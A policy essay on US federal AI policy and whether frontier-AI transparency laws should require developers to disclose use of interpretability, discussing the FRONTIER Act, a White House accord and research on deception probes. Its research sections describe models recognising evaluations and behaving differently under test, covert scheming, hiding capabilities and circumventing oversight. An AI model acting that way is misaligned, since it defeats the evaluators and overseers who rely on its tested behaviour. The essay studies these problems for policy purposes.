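The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. One passage, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood". Technologists know in general how large language models work, but they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to predict what any one system will do.

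The White House wanted to make AI more interpretable mainly so that the government could use it more. An unpredictable system is difficult to use in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake. A naval analyst, for example, might need to know whether a model classified a ship as hostile because of its radar signature or because of an irrelevant detail in the image. Legislators in California and New York were more concerned that a model might cause a disaster. Research on models' internals can serve both aims, but a programme designed to make military systems reliable might never study whether models deceive their developers.

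The passage contains three recommendations:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, should launch a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
- The forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal research investment, should give priority to fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness.
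- The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, should coordinate a hackathon in which US academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws.

All three are addressed to agencies, so a company that declined to lend its model to the hackathon would break no rule. The passage sets no budget or deadline, and AGORA's editors classify the whole plan as applying primarily to the government.

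Elsewhere in the plan, the White House recommended that the government buy large language models only from companies that ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It did not recommend a similar purchasing condition for interpretability, such as buying models for military use only from companies that supply evidence from the model's internals.

The plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, partly because academic research often relies on access to weights and training data. Open weights could help interpretability more than a hackathon would, because they let outside researchers record the activations needed to train a probe. But the plan lets developers decide whether to release their models' weights.

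### Money and programmes since the plan

The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on 14 January 2026, covers the plan's first six months. Committee staff restated the recommendation on interpretability but reported no programme or grant under it. The funding they reported was for other purposes. NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated, AI-enabled laboratories and had committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will build open models for science.

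The open models could help interpretability researchers indirectly, because anyone will be able to study their internals, but the findings may not carry over to a much larger commercial model. That the staff did not mention DARPA is weak evidence that the agency had done nothing, since the committee oversees civilian science and not the Pentagon.

The strategic plan was also unfinished in January 2026. The only progress the staff cited was a request for public comments that NSF had announced in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. A finished plan would set priorities for how agencies spend the money Congress has given them, but it would not provide money itself.

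Critics have argued that the administration undercut its own priority by trying to shrink NSF, which supports much of the country's academic computer science. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026, published about two months before the Action Plan, would have cut the agency's funding from roughly $9 billion to $3.9 billion. The criticism is fair as a comment on the administration's intentions, but Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion in January 2026. NSF's total budget is also a poor guide to interpretability funding, because interpretability has no line of its own and a university group could lose its grant even in a year when the agency is well funded.

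Federal funding can create duties, but only by contract. If a developer accepted DARPA money to build a better deception probe, it would probably have to report its results to the agency. A developer that wanted to keep its methods private could choose not to apply.

Congress has considered more money for CAISI, one of the agencies that the plan names. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released as a draft on 4 June 2026, would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have CAISI oversee frontier developers, so much of that money would probably pay for supervision instead of research.

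### Executive action against state laws

The federal government could affect interpretability disclosure more by removing state requirements than by funding research. Valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Preemption must come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so a president cannot repeal SB 53 by executive order.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Three weeks later, the White House recommended in its Action Plan that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, but added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

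President Trump went further in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its two main measures. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Losing that money would pressure California's legislators, but it would not suspend SB 53, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks.

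Two other instructions in the order relate more closely to interpretability. The Commerce Department must look for state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Congress has probably not given the commission, which regulates communications networks, authority over how companies report on their models.

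In a legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The theory would also be hard to apply to SB 53, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe and follow their own safety practices, while Colorado's original act regulated how AI systems influence decisions such as hiring.

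Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled on the theory. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Litigation can therefore narrow a state's law without a court finding it invalid. A state considering whether to require disclosures about model internals would have to weigh the cost of defending that requirement in court.

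### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the most developed federal bill on catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors, building on their June draft. The bill resembles the state laws and would require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

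Unlike SB 53, the bill has a term for what happens inside a model. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the restriction would extend to later models trained largely on its "outputs, weights, or internal representations". The purpose is to stop a company from evading an order by copying a restricted model's abilities into a new one. The section does not require anyone to study those representations.

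| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Framework topics | Ten | Nine, with minimum requirements that federal officials must set |
| Redacted passages | The developer keeps them for five years | The developer also sends officials an unredacted copy |
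| Loss of control as an incident | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No injury required |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly compliance audits for large developers, and continuing assessment of the very largest |
| False statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Knowingly false statements in the transparency report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

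A developer's duties regarding a deception probe would be mostly the same as in California, but they would also apply to some smaller companies. A company with $200 million in revenue, which needs no framework under state law, would need one if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

The July text gives interpretability less room than SB 53 does in one respect, because its list of framework topics omits two of California's that fit work on model internals well. These are the mitigations a developer applies after an assessment and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. But the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. These rules must cover the bill's listed topics "at a minimum", so officials could arguably also require each company to explain whether it uses model internals and for what. Officials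 could also require more information in incident reports by regulation, which could include an explanation based on the model's activations.

The yearly audit would check only whether a company had followed its framework. The auditor would have a right to all records, staff, systems and information "reasonably necessary" for that job. As with a compliance audit in Illinois, that right would cover model internals only if the framework relied on them.

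The bill would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier can hardly judge this for a model that may be hiding its capabilities, so she could ask to examine its activations as information reasonably necessary for her assessment. A company that wrongly refused could pay up to $1 million a day, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on her access.

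No clause requires the verifier to ask about a model's internals. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of verification, praised the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". But the under secretary could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier that detected misconduct only by reading a model's chain of thought could lose its licence, given how much control OpenAI's Astra has over what it writes there. Officials would also have to set minimum requirements for assessments. They could use these powers to make examining internals a normal part of verification, though the bill does not require them to.

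The consequences of a bad finding are less certain. If a verifier recommended that a company install an activation monitor, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The July text penalises a company that fails to respond but does not clearly penalise one that responds by rejecting the recommendation. The secretary could restrict the model only if the risk was imminent. Fathom wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

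### What the bill would do to the state laws

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting.

Section 9 describes these areas broadly enough to cover almost everything a state might ask about interpretability. Transparency includes the results and methodologies of tests for catastrophic risk, so New York's DIGIT could not make companies publish how often a probe was wrong. Auditing includes any requirement to give an assessor "access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code", so California could not compel the access that its November report recommends. A state could still set its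 own contract terms when it buys AI systems and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws could probably continue, except for any part that relies on a breach of SB 53.

The word "new" makes the effect on existing laws unclear. It could mean only obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. It could also mean any obligation that federal law does not already impose. Trahan's office favours something closer to the broader reading. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office expects the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized".

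On that broader reading, states would lose their powers as soon as the July text became law, because Section 9 contains no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If a company had promised California it would run a probe before each release, that promise might be unenforceable during that year.

Trahan has since moved away from this approach. On 19 November 2026, she published an outline of a revised bill that converts section 9 to "floor preemption", which preserves state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. A floor would preserve New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" if officials or courts considered it more protective than the federal wording, which requires only "information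 relating to how" a developer carries them out. Laws that protect people in different ways would be harder to compare, for example if a state required companies to publish a probe's error rates while federal rules let a verifier examine the probe in confidence.

Trahan's outline would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports. This would address Fathom's complaint. If a verifier concluded that a company could not detect sabotage without a monitor on activations, officials could perhaps order the company to install one. Such an order would bind one company after a finding about its safeguards, but it would still be the closest any of these proposals comes to a legal duty to use interpretability.

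### Other bills and the next Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, is one of two proposals that would involve the government directly in testing. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Biometric Update noted that the department already runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers, but expected scrutiny of the decision to have an energy agency approve AI products. Developers would have to give the department materials on request, including a model's weights. Government scientists could then run their own probes or steering experiments, regardless of which methods the developer preferred.

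Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewable every ten years, and would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release. Officials could examine a model's internals more easily there than an outside laboratory could with chat access, but they could also use the facilities only for behavioural tests.

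None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a House vote in December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but that it is unclear what they will do about AI. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. A bill will therefore probably need support from both parties to become law, which makes it more likely to resemble Obernolte and Trahan's than Jayapal's.

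The remaining disagreement is mostly about preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which the head of a technology trade association asked for a harmonised national approach and EPIC's director wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The duties most relevant to interpretability all concern catastrophic risk, so even in his view they would belong in a federal law.

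### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

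Each company agreed to four layers of oversight. The first is internal controls to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team must check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently. A committee of independent board members must receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

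The accord's commitment to monitor alignment during training covers what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, using features in the model's activations to flag transcripts for concepts such as deception. But a company could also meet the commitment by having a second model read transcripts or chains of thought. The accord's four commitments do not mention interpretability, weights or activations, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method.

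The outside auditor determines whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Whether this involves examining the model's internals depends on what the company has built. Even if the company relies on a monitor that reads activations, the accord gives the auditor no right to see the activations or the monitor's scores. The company, not the government, chooses the auditor, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings. OpenAI went much further than the accord requires by bringing in Goodfire's interpretability researchers under a programme it linked to the accord, but another signatory could hire an auditor who examines only outputs and still meet its commitments.

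In a June 2026 order, Trump had already established a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that order with the accord, which the president described as "self-policing". On 4 October he also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The report's recommendations would need further action to bind developers.

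The accord's most important effect on interpretability may come through state laws. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and California and New York require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the six companies agreed on how to validate a deception probe, those covered by the state laws would have to explain how they had taken that agreement into account, even though it was voluntary and the federal government could not enforce it.

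Antitrust law may make the companies hesitate. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared test for probes would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases, because it would not restrict what any company sells. A joint promise not to release any model until it passed that test would be riskier, but it would do more to make companies use interpretability.

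## Should transparency laws name interpretability?

There is a good case for requiring large developers to state whether and how they examined a model's internals when they assessed catastrophic risk. The case for requiring interpretability evidence is much weaker, because current methods can fail badly outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. But behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses, and readers of SB 53 transparency reports often cannot tell which kind of evidence a company relied on.

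### From Amodei's essay to Anthropic's proposals

In April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He supported requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, "including how they're using interpretability to test models before release". He expected companies to learn from one another's disclosures and the public to see which companies were behaving more responsibly. He hoped the field would eventually produce an "MRI for AI", a scan that could find many kinds of fault in a model, including a tendency to deceive. But he thought it was too early to require such scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

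Anthropic's own legislative proposals were less specific. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), the company wanted developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their tests, results and mitigations. It did not mention interpretability and warned against rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated "within months". When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September, it again left out interpretability but wanted future rules to require "greater detail about the tests, evaluations, and mitigations".

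Requiring more detail about tests would cover a deception probe that a company used as a test, but it would not clearly require a company that never examines activations to say so. Amodei's wording comes closer to requiring this, because a company asked how it uses interpretability would have to say if it doesn't.

By June 2026, Amodei wanted much stronger regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft and called for mandatory third-party testing and government power to block dangerous models. Under the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay, system cards would summarise "testing methodologies and results", and independent evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models. The framework names neither interpretability nor white-box access. But it proposes that a public risk report should let readers reach a conclusion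 about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all the developer's information. A company whose confidence in a model depended on a probe would find it hard to meet that standard without mentioning the probe.

### Other proposals

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, says that Amodei's proposed disclosure rule "could be helpful" but might not provide enough information to rank companies' efforts. Standard metrics might make ranking possible, though the memo considers them potentially premature. It mainly recommends research funding, research agreements between federal agencies and interpretability specialists, and a preference for interpretable models in government purchasing. An agency could, for example, count its inability to understand a model as a cost when comparing bids. That would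 also require a way to rank models, so the purchasing preference depends on measurements that the memo says do not yet exist.

The most detailed list of proposed disclosures covers models that developers use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining their own infrastructure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers describe their safeguards for these models, including "specific monitoring techniques such as probes or classifiers". Developers would also report how they had tried to defeat those safeguards and how the models scored on tests of evaluation awareness. The proposal is meant to inform both system cards and the confidential summaries required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. To protect sensitive details, developers would publish only general or redacted summaries and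 give the rest to regulators and trusted third parties.

This list comes close to requiring developers to state whether and how they examine their models' internals. But it mentions probes only as an example of monitoring, so a company that monitored its models' text could answer the question without mentioning activations. A law meant to reveal that a company does no interpretability work would need to require companies to say whether they do any.

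### The case for naming it: models that recognise tests

A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it.

Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this problem in a 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one experimental training run, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made covert misbehaviour less likely. If so, a model's test results can improve during training partly because it gets better at recognising tests.

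Later models more often mention being tested, at least in some evaluations, as Apollo found with GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

In these cases, evaluators could see a warning in the models' own text. Heidari and colleagues studied cases with little or no such warning, using six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe for each model from 16 pairs of prompts taken from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations to get a direction, then checked whether that direction could separate real user conversations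 from questions in a test of honesty.

The probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on all six models at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen pair of examples in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also had another model check 3,000 outputs from each model for signs of evaluation awareness, and it found none in at least 93.9% of them. The probes' scores correlated only weakly with the few signs that did appear, with correlations below 0.19.

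A company that read only these models' text would therefore have missed whatever the probes detected. It is less certain that the probes detected awareness, because honesty questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style as well as purpose, and a probe might respond to those differences. Steering provides some further evidence. When the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluation side in four of the models, this could make them more likely to write about being evaluated, so the direction has some causal connection with the idea of a test.

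*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that much of models' apparent ability to recognise tests depends on prompt format. Rewriting the prompts neutrally broke that ability in 13 of 36 models. Probes still detected a signal, scoring up to 0.86.

In the same study, steering changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when researchers steered it towards "deployment" and riskier when they steered it towards "evaluation", which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better in tests than in real use. The result still supports the claim that a model's representation of its situation can affect its test results, but developers can't assume they know the direction of the effect.

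These findings support asking developers how they deal with evaluation awareness, but they don't establish that interpretability is the only way to deal with it. A developer could also build more realistic tests, or replay tasks from actual use, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work. But if the model recognises those as tests too and doesn't write that down, the developer has few places to look for evidence other than the model's internals.

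### The case against: probes that learn the wrong thing

Lie detection shows that probes can look promising and still be hard to validate. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that detect deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier research, including several from the 2025 study, and found that each failed at least one test.

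The researchers told three open models to play characters who believe false things, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They asked factual questions and checked whether the probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true answers. Most of the older probes did fairly well. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

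To remove that shortcut, the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction. In a further test, they separated truth from obedience. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUROC scores of four probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters.

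| What the probe's training data contrasted | True and false answers after different instructions | Both answers after the same instruction | True answers that disobey a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
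| True and false statements, including some where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score well below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the answers in the wrong order. On the test with the formatting rule, the first three probes mostly treated true answers that disobeyed instructions as lies. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanied lying in their training data.

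Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the last row themselves. Its results show that better training data can fix some of these failures, but also how quickly a method can become outdated. The researchers designed the training data with these particular confusions in mind, so the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive than it looks. They warn that other confusions probably remain and might cause their probe to fail.

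The study's relevance may also be limited, because it counts an answer as a lie if the answer contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a character. A model that subverts its developer's monitoring is doing something quite different. The study is therefore better evidence that probes can learn the wrong thing than of how often they would miss a dangerous deception.

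Perfect scores can be misleading for the same reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject scored 1.000 on other subjects, but the paper acknowledges that it may have learned to recognise the prompts rather than a general sign of deception. All the lies came from prompts proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The study also used a small model and only 12 facts per subject.

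Researchers haven't settled on a standard way to build probes either. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), probes for deception and sycophancy generalized better to new datasets when they used a few directions derived from the model's personas instead of its raw activations. A law written in early 2026 that specified how to build a probe might have needed revision by the end of the year.

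Feature analysis can help investigators find a problem they did not know to look for, such as a hidden goal, but it is hard to know what it has missed. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% of the total. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but Anthropic was still using them in 2026.

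A missing feature matters most when a developer wants to show that a model does not have a dangerous goal. Researchers can investigate a deception feature if they find one, but failing to find one might only mean that they have not mapped that part of the model. A central problem for regulation, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), is whether interpretability can support credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent. The paper describes this problem as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

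### What each side can answer

Supporters of naming interpretability can reply that SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments even though behavioural tests are also immature. A law can require companies to disclose a method whether or not the method is reliable. If a company relied partly on an unreliable probe when it decided to release a model, the public has good reason to know.

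Opponents can answer that naming a method gives it status. "We examined the model's activations and found no sign of deception" sounds more authoritative than "we asked the model many questions", but the probe behind the first statement might classify disobedience as lying. This is a serious objection to a rule that requires companies to report only whether they looked inside their models. It is weaker against a rule that also requires them to report how the method performed on examples unlike its training data. Readers would then see both the 0.901 and the 0.328 for the "Did you lie?" probe.

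Whether a statute would lock in an outdated technique depends on its wording. A law that named sparse autoencoders would soon look odd to many researchers, but one that required companies to say whether they use a model's weights or activations to assess or control catastrophic risk would cover sparse autoencoders, probes, steering and methods that nobody has invented yet. Congress has a precedent of sorts in the FRONTIER Act, whose drafters referred to a model's "internal representations" without naming any technique for studying them. The definition should also exclude reading a chain of thought, or companies could answer yes based only on the model's text.

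A more fundamental objection is that regulators don't need to understand a technology's internals. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor calls the opposite view the "fallacy of inscrutability". He points out that many effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, don't involve examining the model's internals. In his view, reliable performance under real conditions is what matters.

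Kapoor is right about many harms. If a model gives bad tax advice, users and regulators can observe the results and correct them. His standard is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because nobody wants to learn from real conditions that a model will help with a biological attack. Developers have to rely on tests beforehand, and those tests can be misleading if the model recognises them. This supports asking for other evidence about that problem, but it does not make interpretability the right tool for every risk.

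Finally, a disclosure requirement could discourage companies from doing interpretability work, as current law already does. Requiring them to disclose when they have done none would weaken that effect slightly, because they could not skip the work without telling the public.

### Three ways to write the law

Lawmakers could leave the statutes as they are, require developers to state whether and how they examine their models' internals, or require them to produce evidence from those internals for specified risks.

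| | No named method, as now | Duty to state whether and how | Duty to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that does no interpretability work | Can leave the subject out | Must disclose that it does none | Must begin such work for the specified risks |
| Developer that relied on a probe to release a model | Must summarise the assessment, perhaps without mentioning the probe | Must disclose the probe, what it was for and how well it performed | Must submit the result and meet any standard that officials set |
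| When a better method appears | The law needs no change | Developers' answers change but the law does not | Officials may have to revise the methods they accept |
| Main weakness | Readers can't tell what kind of evidence supports a conclusion | A company may run a token probe to avoid answering "none" | A poor method may pass the official test and create false confidence |

Anthropic has requested more detailed rules about all assessments. Such rules would fix much of what is weak in the current design without naming interpretability. But if a company disclosed nothing about its models' internals, readers would still not know whether it had done any work on them.

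### What a developer with nothing to report would disclose

Suppose a large developer relies entirely on behavioural tests. It reports today that it assessed its new model for deception and found the risk to be low. Under a duty to state whether and how it examined internals, it would have to add something like this:

> We did not use this model's weights or activations in any assessment of catastrophic risk or in any safeguard. We based our conclusion about deception on the model's answers and written reasoning. In 18% of our test samples, the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

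The law would require the last sentence only if it also covered evaluation awareness, as Charnock and colleagues suggest it should. Without that sentence, the public would learn what kind of evidence the company lacked but not how much that mattered.

Readers of the whole statement would learn that the company's conclusion depends on the model behaving normally in tests, and that the model sometimes identified its situation as a possible test. A journalist or legislator could ask how the company had dealt with that. An auditor would know that there was no probe to check. If another developer with a similar model reported using steering to study the same problem, customers could compare the two approaches. If the first company later advertised that it could see what its models were thinking, the attorney general could quote the statement to contradict that claim.

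Readers would not learn whether the model was deceptive, whether a probe would have found anything, or whether the company's behavioural tests were effective. They also could not safely conclude that the company was less careful than one that ran a probe. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution. A company that takes this precaution and applies its strictest safeguards has less need to know whether the model is hiding further knowledge. The form should therefore include space for developers to explain why they did not use the model's internals.

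The form would also need to discourage token answers. If it had only a yes-or-no box, a company could run an old probe on fifty prompts and tick "yes". The form should ask which conclusion depended on the evidence and how often the method erred on examples unlike its training data. A company that had run only a token probe would then have to write that no conclusion depended on it, which is not much better than answering "none".

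This disclosure would take very little effort for a company that does no interpretability work. A company with a sophisticated monitor would have more to write and more to protect, but it could publish the monitor's purpose and general accuracy while giving only officials the details that might help someone evade it. New York's DIGIT could arguably introduce such a form by rule, while California would need legislation.

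### Why a duty to produce evidence is premature

Suppose a statute required every large developer to use model internals to show that a new model was not deceiving its evaluators. Officials would have to decide what counted as enough evidence. If they required a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.9, the "Did you lie?" probe would pass with a score of 0.901 when true and false answers followed different instructions, but fail when they followed the same instruction. Officials would therefore have to specify the test data as well as the score, and update both as researchers found new ways for probes to go wrong.

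Even a probe that passed every official test would not establish that deception was absent. A certificate from a method that nobody could fully validate might then lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. For this reason, Amodei's 2025 objection to mandatory scans still applies, although the methods have improved. He was willing to bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, so lawmakers might reasonably revisit the question.

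A narrower duty could help in the meantime. If a model often recognises tests, the law could require its developer to provide some evidence that holds even if the model knows it is being tested. The developer might use steering, a validated probe, or records of how the model behaved in actual use. The law would name the problem instead of the method, so it would not force a company to use a probe where better evidence was available. Someone would still have to decide how much awareness is too much, which is difficult when the model may not express much of it.

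The disclosure duty would also be easier to pass than a duty to produce evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviewed proposals up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic already publishes some of what a disclosure rule would require, and a company that does no interpretability work could comply by writing a paragraph. But California's Legislature removed more detailed disclosure duties from SB 53 in 2025, so even a short question about model internals could meet opposition.
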